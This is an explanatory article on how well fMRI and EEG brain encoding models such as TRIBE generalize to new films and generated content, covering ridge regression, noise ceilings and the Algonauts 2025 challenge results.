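# How well fMRI and EEG encoding models generalize to novel generated content

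## What a brain encoding model is and what counts as new content

A brain encoding model is a computer model that predicts how a person's brain would respond to a stimulus, such as a picture, a sound, a sentence or a film clip. Neuroscientists build these models from recordings of people's brain activity while they watched or listened, usually made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) or electroencephalography (EEG). A decoding model instead recovers the stimulus from the response.

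Encoding models began as a way to test ideas about what each part of the brain represents. If a description of a film's motion predicts activity in some patch of cortex, that patch probably carries information about motion. Some researchers now use the models in place of brain recordings. *Neurological Plausibility of AI-Generated Music for Commercial Environments* (2026), for example, ran AI-generated music through a public encoding model instead of recording any listeners. Whether such predictions can be trusted depends on how accurately the model predicts responses to material unlike its training data.

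### What fMRI and EEG record

fMRI measures blood, not neurons. When neurons in a region become more active, the flow of oxygenated blood to them rises by more than they use, and the surplus slightly brightens the scanner's image, because blood with and without oxygen has different magnetic properties. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in a review of the theory and methods behind fMRI, put the typical change at 0.6–0.8% of the baseline signal. It peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes 12 to 20 seconds to return to baseline. So fMRI can place a response to within a few millimetres, but a camera cut, a spoken word and a laugh inside the same two seconds blur into one another. The signal also follows the input arriving at a region's synapses more closely than the firing of its neurons, and it drops out near the sinuses and ear canals, which costs data from the orbitofrontal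 cortex and the lower temporal lobes. Even its direction can mislead. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured both the ordinary fMRI signal and oxygen use in 40 volunteers doing arithmetic and memory tasks. In about 40% of the voxels (small cubes of brain) with a significant fMRI change, oxygen use moved the opposite way. A perfect encoding model would reproduce that discrepancy, since the blood signal is all it ever sees.

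EEG measures voltage at the scalp relative to a reference electrode, such as one on the earlobe. The voltage comes mostly from pyramidal neurons, whose small currents add up because the cells lie side by side in the cortex. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a response visible at the scalp involves millions of synapses. EEG can follow brain activity on a scale of milliseconds, but it locates that activity poorly because many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same scalp voltages. Deep sources are especially hard to recover. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* gives the usual spatial resolution as 6–9 cm, or 2–3 cm after a correction that estimates current density at the scalp. It also argues that EEG's timing is less exact than usually assumed, because the spread of current through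 the head blurs timing as well as location.

### The standard recipe

*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial by Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), describes the usual procedure for fMRI. Participants first see or hear many stimuli while the scanner records their brain activity. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, which many image studies use, each participant who finished saw roughly 9,000 photographs that no other participant saw, plus 1,000 that were shared across participants and serve as the test set.

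The researchers then turn each stimulus into numbers, called features. These can be hand-made labels for the objects in a scene, but today they more often come from a pretrained neural network, called the feature extractor. The researchers run the same pictures or clips through this network and save its internal activations. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), for example, uses about 78,000 features per stimulus.

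Because the blood response lags, the model includes several copies of each feature, each at a different delay. That same study uses delays of two, four and six seconds. The regression gives every feature a separate weight at each delay, so it fits the shape of the blood response in each voxel instead of assuming one shape for the whole brain.

The next step is a linear map from features to brain. Let $X$ be a table with one row per time point and one column per feature, and let $y$ be the recorded response of a single voxel. Ridge regression looks for the weights $b$ that minimize

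$$\|y - Xb\|^2 + \lambda \|b\|^2,$$

and the solution has a closed form:

$$\hat{b} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a model with more features than time points could fit the training recordings perfectly, including their noise, with infinitely many different sets of weights. *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding in a massive individual fMRI dataset* (2024) had more time points (69,202) than features (16,384) but still used ridge regression because it generalizes better.

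Researchers choose $\lambda$ by fitting the model on part of the training data with a range of values and keeping the one that best predicts the rest. Neighbouring fMRI samples resemble each other, so a random split puts near-copies in both parts. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) avoids most of this overlap by keeping contiguous stretches of film together.

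Researchers do this separately for each voxel, and a typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels. They then use the fitted model to predict responses to stimuli that weren't used in the fitting, and correlate those predictions with the recorded responses. EEG encoding models work in much the same way, but they predict the voltage at an electrode at a given moment instead of a voxel's response.

### A nonlinear model for several people at once

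Ridge regression assumes that brain responses are a weighted sum of the network's features, and researchers usually fit it to one person and one type of input at a time. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) at Meta built *TRIBE*, a nonlinear model trained on several people and several types of input together. Its training data come from four people who were each scanned while watching about 65 hours of the sitcom *Friends* and several films.

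TRIBE starts with three frozen networks, so training on brain data doesn't change them. A language model reads each word of the transcript together with the 1,024 words before it. An audio model processes the soundtrack in 60-second chunks, and a video model takes in 64 frames covering the preceding four seconds. TRIBE samples the activations of all three twice per second, compresses each set to 1,024 numbers and joins them. It averages the video features over the whole frame, which discards where things were on the screen. The TRIBE team expects this to hurt predictions in early visual areas, which are laid out like a map of the visual field.

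The joined features then pass through an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It processes a window of 100 scanner samples, about two and a half minutes, and its prediction at one moment can depend on what happened at others, whereas ridge regression can only add up features at a few fixed delays. A separate linear layer for each participant then converts the transformer's output into responses for 1,000 parcels, patches of cortex whose responses are averaged over many voxels. Before the transformer, TRIBE adds a learned code for each participant to the features. Participants share everything else before the final layer, so one person's recordings help to predict another's. In the team's ablations, removing the transformer lowered the average score the most, from 0.31 to 0.23, while training a separate model for each person lowered it only to 0.29.

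TRIBE also blanks out text, audio or video at random during training, always leaving at least one. This keeps the model from relying too heavily on any one input and lets it predict brain responses to a silent film or a podcast.

Its successor, TRIBE v2, keeps this design and is trained on data from 25 people across four datasets (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*). It predicts activity at 20,484 points on the cortical surface and in 8,802 voxels below it. For new content, its most important addition is an output layer for an "unseen subject". Training uses this shared layer instead of the personal ones 10% of the time, so the layer has to fit everyone reasonably well. When a user gives TRIBE v2 a new video without specifying a viewer, this layer estimates the group's response.

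### What the score measures and what it ignores

The usual encoding score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses on held-out data. For a measured series $y$ and a prediction $\hat{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})(\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means no linear relation. Noise in the recordings keeps even a perfect model below 1. Take one parcel and four clips:

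| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Pearson $r$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured response | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | | |
| Prediction A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Prediction B (A doubled) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |

Prediction B is twice as large as A throughout and its squared error is nine times as great, but the correlation is the same. Adding 10 to every number in either prediction would also leave the correlation unchanged. A high correlation therefore means that a model predicts the pattern of rises and falls in a region's response, but the predicted changes may still be the wrong size. This may matter little for a single parcel, since doubling every prediction doesn't change the order of the clips. It matters more when someone averages predictions over a large region, because parcels with exaggerated predictions then dominate the average.

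TRIBE v2 is trained to minimize squared error, which penalizes predictions with the wrong scale, but only on the training material. The same clip evokes a somewhat different response each time, so a model that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average response. *MultiFlow* (2026) cites the still unconfirmed hypothesis that this is one reason current encoders generalize poorly to unfamiliar material.

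Preprocessing also removes some information about the size of brain responses before a model is trained. Raw fMRI values come in arbitrary units that shift between sessions, so researchers z-score them to make sessions comparable. For each voxel or parcel, they subtract the session's mean and divide by the session's standard deviation. A session in TRIBE's data lasts about 15 minutes. If one episode kept a region more active throughout than another episode in a different session, both recordings would still average zero after z-scoring, and a model trained on them could not learn the difference. This limits the model's use for comparing how much two long videos engage a region.

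Preprocessing can change a model's score, so two published correlations are comparable only if the preprocessing matches. When *StimFlow* (2026) re-ran an earlier model, SynBrain, on z-scored data, the correlation was lower than in the original paper, which had kept each voxel's mean. Slow drifts in the signal can also inflate scores. *TRIBE v2* found that a model with a long time window could use these drifts to appear accurate in regions that are otherwise hard to predict, and removed them even though this lowered the scores.

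### Three senses of "new"

Nearly every encoding study tests its model on new stimuli, but the word covers three rather different situations.

The mildest form of new content is an unseen item of a familiar kind. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that supplied brain recordings for six seasons of *Friends* and four films, and first tested models on season seven. Researchers call this an in-distribution test because the new episodes had the same actors, sets and style of dialogue as the earlier ones.

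An out-of-distribution test uses content of an unfamiliar kind. The competition's final round used films whose nature the organizers kept secret until the round began. *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI* (2026) removes every picture containing a particular concept, such as an animal, from one participant's training data, then tests only on pictures containing that concept. How unfamiliar the animals are is debatable, because the other participants' data still include them, and the feature extractor was almost certainly trained on pictures of animals too.

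Ordinary AI output also counts as new content. TRIBE v2 was trained on a sitcom, feature films, podcast stories and short filmed clips, and AI-generated material was not one of its training categories. That alone does not make brain responses to a generated video hard to predict. A realistic generated street scene may well be closer to the training data than a silent film from the 1920s, so the distance has to be measured rather than inferred from the label "AI-generated".

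In the third situation, someone optimizes the content against the encoding model itself. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) adjusts an image step by step to raise the model's predicted activity in a chosen region. The result is an image that "according to the encoder, should maximally drive that region". This is only a prediction, because the procedure doesn't measure any brain's response to the image.

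A model can pass the *Friends* test and fail on unfamiliar films because it may rely on regularities that hold only in its training material. In a sitcom, faces nearly always come with voices, so a model could predict the response of a face-selective region partly from the sound of speech. It would lose almost no accuracy on the next season but predict poorly on a silent film. The ridge penalty can also cause failure. Along any direction in feature space, ridge multiplies the weight that ordinary regression would give by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $s^2$ measures how much the training stimuli varied in that direction. The weight keeps about 99% of its size when $s^2$ is a hundred times $\lambda$, but only about 1% when $s^2$ is a hundredth of $\lambda$. So when new content differs from the training set mainly in ways the training set hardly varied, the model predicts almost no change in the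 brain's response, even if the actual response changes. The competition's linear baseline scored 0.20 on season seven and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films, though differences in recording noise may account for some of the gap.

Passing a test on unfamiliar films doesn't show that a model will predict responses to optimized content either, because optimized content is selected using the model's own predictions. Suppose that, across a large pool of images, a model's prediction equals the true response plus an independent error, and that the response and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Predictions and true responses then correlate at about 0.71. But for the images with the highest predictions, the true responses will on average be only half as far above the mean as predicted, because selecting for high predictions also selects for large positive errors. Step-by-step optimization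 is likely to do worse, since it can produce images outside the pool that are unlike any for which the error has been measured.

The same video can be ordinary AI output or optimized content, depending on how it was made and selected. A video made for other reasons is ordinary AI output, even if someone later computes its predicted brain response. If someone instead generates two hundred videos and keeps the one with the highest predicted response, or evolves videos over many rounds under the guidance of an encoding model, as *NEvo* (2026) does, the result is optimized content, however natural it looks.

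## How noise limits the score a model can reach

Part of the Algonauts baseline's drop on unfamiliar films could come from the recordings rather than the model. If the participants were sleepier during those films, or moved more in the scanner, even a perfect model would have scored lower. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect model could reach on those recordings, and divide the raw score by it to get a normalized score. The normalized score is accurate only if the ceiling is, and researchers often use a ceiling that is too low or that was estimated for a different kind of recording.

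### From repeated recordings to a ceiling

Suppose a participant watches the same film several times. Write a voxel's response at time $t$ of viewing $\ell$ as

$$y_t^{(\ell)} = s_t + \eta_t^{(\ell)}.$$

The signal $s$ is the part that recurs in every viewing. The noise $\eta$ is everything else, including scanner noise and brain activity unrelated to the film. Assume that the noise is independent from one viewing to the next, and let $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_\eta^2$ be the variances of signal and noise over time. Two viewings have only the signal in common, so the correlation between them is

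$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}.$$

A perfect model predicts $s$ exactly, and its correlation with a single viewing is

$$C_1 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2}} = \sqrt{\rho}.$$

This is higher than $\rho$ because only one side of the comparison is noisy. Averaging $n$ viewings leaves the signal alone and divides the noise variance by $n$, which raises the ceiling to

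$$C_n = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_\eta^2/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

| Correlation between two viewings | Ceiling, one viewing | Ceiling, mean of 2 | Ceiling, mean of 10 | Ceiling, mean of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose a voxel's responses to two viewings correlate at 0.2, and a model's raw score is 0.25. If the researchers compared the model's prediction with the response to a single viewing, the ceiling is 0.45 and the normalized score is 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. If they compared it with the mean response to two viewings, the normalized score is 0.43. Someone who scores the model against single viewings but divides by the ceiling for the mean of two will report 0.43 instead of 0.56.

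These are ratios of correlations. Squaring them gives the share of explainable variance that the model accounts for, so 0.56 becomes 0.31. It is also easy to forget the square root and use the repeat correlation itself as the ceiling, which in the example would give an impossible score of 0.25/0.2, or 1.25. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, note that researchers often leave the square root out.

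The Natural Scenes Dataset expresses noise differently, as the ratio $q$ of the signal's standard deviation to the noise's. The signal's share of single-trial variance is then $q^2/(q^2+1)$, which equals $\rho$. Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, scanned the dataset's eight participants again while they looked at artificial pictures. In and around visual cortex, $q$ ranged from about 0.75 to 2, so 36–80% of single-trial variance was signal. The highest correlation a model could reach with single trials therefore ranged from 0.60 to 0.89.

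The ratio was highest in early visual areas. Gifford and colleagues think this is because their pictures, mostly gratings, coloured noise and single words, were too simple to activate higher areas strongly. So the ceiling depends on the stimuli as well as the scanner and the participant, and a ceiling measured on photographs may be wrong for another kind of picture. They computed separate ceilings for photographs and for their own pictures when they compared a model's accuracy on the two.

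They also left out points on the cortex where the ceiling was below 0.3 in explained variance. A threshold like this is hard to avoid, because dividing by a ceiling near zero turns small errors into huge scores. But it means a map of normalized scores covers only the parts of the cortex that responded reliably.

### TRIBE's normalized score

d'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE reached an average normalized correlation of 0.54 across its 1,000 parcels. Each participant had watched two films, *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*, twice. The team correlated the two viewings to obtain $\rho_{self}$ and divided TRIBE's score by

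$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+1/\rho_{self}}}.$$

TRIBE's score of 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, so it has to be squared to give the share of explainable variance, which is about 29%. The paper mistakenly says that TRIBE "captures 54% of explainable variance".

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $\rho_{self}$ turns the ceiling formula into $C_2$, the ceiling for the mean of two viewings. The paper doesn't state how many viewings were averaged to produce the recordings that TRIBE predicted. If each recording came from a single viewing, the ceiling is too high and TRIBE's normalized score is too low.

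TRIBE's raw score averaged 0.31 in the team's ablations. If the normalized score of 0.54 is based on the same raw score, the average ceiling was about 0.57 (0.31/0.54), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between repeat viewings. The ceiling for a single viewing would then be about 0.45, and TRIBE's normalized score would be 0.69, or 48% of explainable variance. This is a rough calculation because it treats all parcels as having the same ceiling, which they don't. If the published ceiling is the right one, TRIBE explains 29% of explainable variance (0.54 squared), and the published 54% is nearly double the correct figure. If the single-viewing ceiling is the right one, the published 54% is close to the correct figure, but only by coincidence.

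The noise ceiling was estimated from only two films, and responses to a sitcom or a cartoon may be more or less reliable. People watching a film for the second time also know what is coming. If this changes their responses, the two viewings correlate less, which lowers the estimated ceiling and raises the normalized score. Nobody has measured how large either effect is in these data.

The average also hides large differences between regions. TRIBE scored close to the ceiling in auditory and language areas, so a better model could gain little there on this kind of material. Most of the room for improvement is in other parts of the cortex.

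### Which estimates of the ceiling are too low

The derivation above assumed that the signal is identical in every recording. Maier and colleagues worked out how the usual estimates behave when the signal varies. They treat each recording as a weighted sum of underlying time courses, plus noise. The weights stay roughly constant when one person sees the same stimulus repeatedly under the same conditions. They differ between people, whose brains are organized slightly differently, and they may drift between sessions or as a picture becomes familiar.

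The team derived formulas for four common estimators and analysed a fifth geometrically. They then simulated recordings from a grid of 100 voxels, where the true ceiling is known. Each underlying time course most strongly affects the voxels around one point on the grid. The team moved that point at random between recordings to imitate differences between people.

They compared the simulations with three real datasets:

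- fMRI from one person's primary visual cortex, with 100 pictures shown 12 times each;
- EEG from one person, with 200 pictures shown 80 times each;
- fMRI from 16 people who each watched the first episode of *Sherlock* once.

| Method | How it works | If the signal is the same each time | If the signal varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Correlates the averages of two halves of the recordings, then corrects for the halved data | About right | Too low |
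| Across-trial variance | Subtracts the estimated noise variance from the variance of the average | About right | Too low |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlates one recording with the average of the others | Too low, but improves with more recordings | Too low, even with many recordings |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlates one recording with an average that includes it | Usually too high | Too high with few recordings, too low with many |
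| Leave-one-out prediction | Predicts one recording from the others by regression, then extrapolates to an infinite number | Too low | Too low |

The split-half and variance methods estimate the ceiling for an average of recordings, and the other three estimate it for a single recording. In the split-half and variance methods, the error caused by a varying signal is inversely proportional to the number of recordings. The trial-to-mean method is more likely to mislead, because researchers have used it as an upper bound, yet its estimate fell below the true ceiling from about eight recordings onward in both simulations with varying signals.

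Less often, the estimates are too high. This can happen with the split-half and variance methods when the signal is weak and there are few repeats. Both methods take the square root of a value that chance can push below zero. Researchers set the negative values to zero but keep the values that chance has made too large, which raises the average. Noise that recurs across recordings, such as a slow drift within one scanning run, inflates all five estimates because it looks like signal.

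The estimators behaved much the same in the real data as in the simulations. But many combinations of signal and noise would produce the same curves, so this similarity doesn't establish the true ceiling. For the *Sherlock* recordings, the ceiling for the group average could in principle lie anywhere between the variance estimate and 1. Readers can use the study to judge whether a published ceiling is likely to be too high or too low, but not to estimate the size of the error.

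If the noise ceiling is estimated too low, the normalized score will be too high. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is why studies using leave-one-out prediction, most of them about language, often report models that score above the ceiling. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting an interval from the raw score to the normalized score, capped at 1. For a raw score of 0.25 and a ceiling of at least 0.45, the interval is 0.25 to 0.56, so a paper that reports only the normalized score gives the most favourable value in that range.

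### Ceilings for EEG

Single EEG trials contain very little signal, so researchers show test pictures many times and average the responses. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) reports average ceilings for eight datasets. The highest, 0.87 to 0.98, came from electrodes inside the visual cortex of macaques. The Natural Scenes Dataset had a ceiling of 0.55 with up to three presentations per picture. THINGS-EEG2 had 0.49 with 80 presentations of each test picture. THINGS-EEG1 had 0.30 with 12, even though that average covers only the ten of 48 participants with the most reliable recordings. If an electrode has a ceiling of 0.49 after 80 presentations, the formula for $C_n$ implies that signal makes up at most about 1% of the variance in a single trial.

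Preprocessing changes these figures. The public preprocessed version of THINGS-EEG2 includes whitening, which rescales and recombines the channels to suppress noise they share. Gokce and colleagues note that this raises the signal-to-noise ratio and therefore the estimated ceiling, so they used the original recordings without whitening them. Scores from two studies of the same 80 presentations can therefore be divided by different ceilings, and the normalized scores are comparable only if both studies whitened the data or neither did.

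Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, used the same dataset but estimated a lower and an upper bound for the ceiling. They split the 80 presentations at random into two sets of 40, averaged each set, and scored their models against one of the averages. The lower bound was the correlation between that average and the other one, and the upper bound was its correlation with the average of all 80. They repeated this for 100 random splits. One model used features from a vision network, and another used a language model's representation of picture descriptions. The vision model's score peaked 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared and the language model's at 365 milliseconds, and both peaks exceeded the lower bound. Rong and colleagues concluded that at those moments the models predicted all the explainable signal.

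Crossing the lower bound shows that little is left to explain only if the two averages are almost identical. Both averages contain noise, but a model's prediction needn't, so the true ceiling is the square root of the correlation between the averages. If they correlate at 0.5, the lower bound is 0.5, the true ceiling is 0.71, and the upper bound is $\sqrt{(1+0.5)/2}$, or 0.87. A model that just reaches the lower bound has then explained half of the explainable variance. More generally, if the averages correlate at $R$, such a model has explained a share $R$ of that variance.

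### Predicting a group better than one person's scan does

The same arithmetic applies when the recordings come from several people. Averaging across people removes noise and individual differences, leaving the response they share. For a model that predicts this shared response, as TRIBE v2 can, an obvious benchmark is how well one participant's scan matches the average of the others. A model can beat this benchmark and still be far from the ceiling.

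Suppose that any two people's scans of the same film correlate at 0.2, that they differ only in noise, and that researchers average the scans of 20 people. One more person's scan will correlate with that average at

$$\sqrt{0.2}\times\sqrt{\frac{20\times 0.2}{1+19\times 0.2}} \approx 0.41.$$

A perfect model of the shared response would reach 0.91, the second factor on its own. A model that scores 0.45 predicts the group better than a typical person's scan does, at 0.41, but its normalized score is only 0.49, and it explains 24% of the explainable variance. The person's scan scores low because it contains a lot of that person's noise, which the model's prediction doesn't contain. The 0.41 therefore reflects how noisy one scan is and doesn't limit what a model can achieve.

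Scores on a group average are also not comparable with scores on individuals. In this example, the same model would score only about 0.22 against a single new person. The formulas in Maier and colleagues show that the ceiling for an average approaches 1 as the group grows, while the ceiling for one scan does not change.

Brain responses also differ between people for reasons other than noise. A model that predicts only the shared response can't reach the ceiling for any one individual, because part of that person's repeatable response is specific to them. This matters little when predicting an audience's average response, but more when predicting a particular viewer's.

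### Equal scores, different predictions

Even a correct normalized score is an average, so two models can get the same score in different ways. In a visual area with a few thousand voxels, much of the difference between responses to different pictures may lie along a few dimensions. For example, the whole area may respond more strongly to high-contrast images. A model that captured only this effect could score fairly well in almost every voxel.

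In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) devised a way to check which dimensions a model recovers. They used 515 photographs that all eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen at least three times, and responses from seven early and intermediate visual areas in each hemisphere. For each area, they split a participant's repeated responses into two halves and predicted one half from the other. They repeated this over many random splits and treated the dimensions that kept appearing in the predictions as reproducible. Each of these dimensions gets a weight $\omega_j$ based on how consistently it appeared.

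They then predicted the same responses from a vision network, or from another participant's brain. The predicted patterns span some part of the space of possible responses. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that part, and $u_j$ is a reproducible dimension, then

$$\text{coverage}_j = \|Q^\top u_j\|^2.$$

Coverage is 1 if the predictions can vary fully along that dimension and 0 if they can't vary along it at all. The team averages it over the leading dimensions, weighted by $\omega_j$, and calls the resulting curve a recovery profile.

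The responses were fairly simple, with three dimensions accounting for 88.6% of the total weight. Predictions from another person's brain captured 96% of the leading dimension and 87% of the top ten, which provides a human reference for judging the networks.

The most telling comparison was between networks trained on photographs and copies with random weights. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions predicted the brain about equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other, but the trained version's average coverage was 0.149 higher. To judge whether such gaps were large, Nakamura and colleagues looked at pairs of human brains that predicted a third brain equally well. In 90% of those pairs, the profiles differed by no more than 0.035. The trained and untrained networks differed by more than that in 23 of the 29 cases, and in 21 of them the trained network had better coverage.

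Coverage shows that a model's predictions can vary along a dimension, but not that they vary correctly from picture to picture. It also doesn't identify what each dimension represents. The method needs repeated recordings and has been validated only in early and intermediate visual areas, so it provides little evidence yet about the language or association areas that matter for films.

Still, the result matters for new content, because two models with the same score on the original test may perform very differently on pictures that vary mostly along a dimension only one of them recovers.

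## Tests on unfamiliar films and video games

The largest public test of encoding models on new films is the Algonauts 2025 challenge, which ended in July 2025. Four people each watched almost 80 hours of films and television in a scanner. The organizers, Gifford and colleagues, released the recordings for about 65 of those hours and withheld the rest. The released recordings covered 55 hours of *Friends* (the first six seasons) and ten hours of *The Bourne Supremacy*, *The Wolf of Wall Street*, *Hidden Figures* and the nature documentary *Life*. For the test material, entrants received only the videos and transcripts, and they submitted their predictions to a server that scored them.

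For six months, teams could test their models on season seven of *Friends* as often as they liked. The organizers then revealed six unfamiliar films, totaling about two hours, and gave each team a week and at most ten submissions. Only scores on these films determined the winner. For each film, the server correlated predicted and recorded responses in each of 1,000 brain parcels, then averaged the correlations over parcels, films and people.

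Meta's TRIBE came first out of 263 teams. It scored 0.3195 on *Friends* and 0.2146 on the new films, a drop of about a third. In *Probing Multimodal Fusion in the Brain*, Abdollahi, Mansouri Majoumerd and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler linear model on the same recordings.

| Test material | TRIBE | Linear model of Abdollahi and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.3195 | 0.212 | 1.5 |
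| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2604 | 0.137 | 1.9 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2449 | 0.130 | 1.9 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.2323 | 0.118 | 2.0 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.1924 | 0.094 | 2.0 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.1886 | 0.094 | 2.0 |
| Charlie Chaplin film | 0.1686 | 0.058 | 2.9 |
| Average of the six films | 0.2146 | 0.105 | 2.0 |

(Abdollahi and colleagues list *World of Tomorrow* as *The Wheel of Time*.)

The two ends of the table are as expected. *Pulp Fiction*, which came first, is a live-action American film full of conversation, like much of the training material. The Chaplin film, which came last, is silent and black-and-white. The order in between is harder to explain by unfamiliarity. *Princess Mononoke*, a Japanese animated film, came second even though the training set contained no animated film. *Planet Earth* is a wildlife documentary like *Life*, which was in the training set, although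 d'Ascoli and colleagues count *Planet Earth* as an extreme case of new material.

### Noise or a failure to generalize

A noise ceiling for each of the six films would help separate these explanations, but none of the challenge studies discussed here gives one. TRIBE's published ceiling comes from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*. Outside teams can't compute a ceiling for the test films because they don't have the responses, and *MultiFlow* notes that the dataset offers no repeated viewings for held-out tests. As a partial substitute, the organizers could correlate the four people's responses to each film, which would show how much of the response the four share.

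Noisier recordings could explain all of TRIBE's drop only if the ceiling also fell by a third. The correlation between repeat viewings would have to fall to about 0.09, from the roughly 0.2 estimated earlier for two of the training films. That is a large fall, but possible for a different kind of film.

The organizers' linear baseline gives firmer evidence because it was tested on the same recordings. A lower noise ceiling should reduce every model's score by roughly the same proportion. If noise explained all of TRIBE's loss, the baseline should have dropped from 0.20 on *Friends* to about 0.13 on the new films, but it scored 0.09. So at least a third of the accuracy that the baseline should have kept was lost for some other reason, unless TRIBE somehow came closer to the ceiling on the new films than on *Friends*. TRIBE's own drop could still be mostly noise or mostly a failure of the model.

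The Chaplin film shows the same thing on a smaller scale. TRIBE scored about twice as high as the linear model of Abdollahi and colleagues on the other five films, but nearly three times as high on this one. Noise can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both models. Scotti and Tripathy (*Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, 2025) suggest that TRIBE did well here because its training sometimes blanked out the sound or the text. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it by retraining TRIBE without the blanking and scoring it on the Chaplin film.

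The scores also seem to depend on the recordings. TRIBE scored 0.1483 on *Planet Earth* and 0.2249 on Chaplin for the first participant, but 0.2029 and 0.1289 for the second. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain this reversal, because both people saw the same films and the model had trained on the same material for both. One of them may have been drowsy or restless during one film, or may have responded to it in a personal way that TRIBE's output layer for that person had not learned. With four people and about 20 minutes per film, small differences between films deserve little weight.

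### A close contest and an open leaderboard

TRIBE scored 0.2146, and the next four teams scored 0.2096, 0.2094, 0.2085 and 0.2055. Scotti and Tripathy argue that the type of network hardly mattered. The top two teams used transformers, and the third used a recurrent network, which processes a film step by step while keeping a memory of earlier steps. Scotti and Tripathy's own team, MedARC, came fourth with an encoder that had no nonlinear steps.

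In their view, the ranking was determined by ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of many separately trained models so that their errors partly cancel. TRIBE averaged 1,000 models, weighting each one in every parcel by how well it had predicted that parcel in validation data. The second-placed team had a better ensemble that scored 0.2125 but missed the deadline. MedARC would have reached 0.2117 with one more hour.

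*MultiFlow* gives a rough measure of how much ensembling adds. A single copy of MedARC's model scored 0.2054 on the new films, while an ensemble of 50 scored 0.2171. For VIBE, the second-placed team's model, one copy scored 0.1968 and an ensemble of 20 scored 0.2122. The comparison isn't exact, because the single copies used a different set of feature extractors from the published ensembles. Still, the gains are two to three times the gap between first and second place. A single copy of such a model is therefore likely to perform closer to the single-copy scores on a new video.

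After the contest, the organizers kept the server open and lifted the limit on submissions. On 10 November 2026, the leaderboard for the six films had 27 entries. The best scored 0.25512, about 19% above TRIBE's winning score, and the second scored 0.25333. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading entry, which uses at least eleven pretrained networks and nine rounds of refinement.

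In the last round, the team added a correction to its existing predictions and chose how strongly to apply it, with a separate coefficient for each of the 24 combinations of person and film. Scores that the server had already returned for those people and films informed the choice. Consider a single parcel. Let $p$ be the existing prediction and $q$ the correction, scaled to the same variance and uncorrelated with each other, and let $r_p$ and $r_q$ be their correlations with the hidden response. The mixture $p + cq$ then scores

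$$\frac{r_p + c\,r_q}{\sqrt{1+c^2}},$$

which is highest at $c = r_q/r_p$, where it equals $\sqrt{r_p^2 + r_q^2}$. This is never lower than $r_p$. A correction that correlates with the hidden response at only 0.03 raises a score of 0.25 to 0.2518, which is about the gap between the top two entries. A correction that correlates at −0.03 helps just as much, because the returned scores reveal that $c$ should be negative.

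In the real system, one coefficient covers 1,000 parcels, so chance can't raise the score much. The larger problem is that the coefficients were tuned to these six films using returned scores, which wouldn't be available for a new video. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not an untouched test of generalization. During the contest, the ten-submission limit left much less room for such tuning, so TRIBE's 0.2146 is a better guide to accuracy on a new film than the current record.

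Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that used no returned scores. They fitted several models on *Friends* and held out each of the four training films in turn. Choosing separate weights for each large-scale brain network beat equal weights in all 16 combinations of person and film, with an average gain of 0.006 to 0.011 per person. Some of their system's improvement therefore carries over to new films, but these gains are much smaller than its 0.04 lead over TRIBE on the leaderboard.

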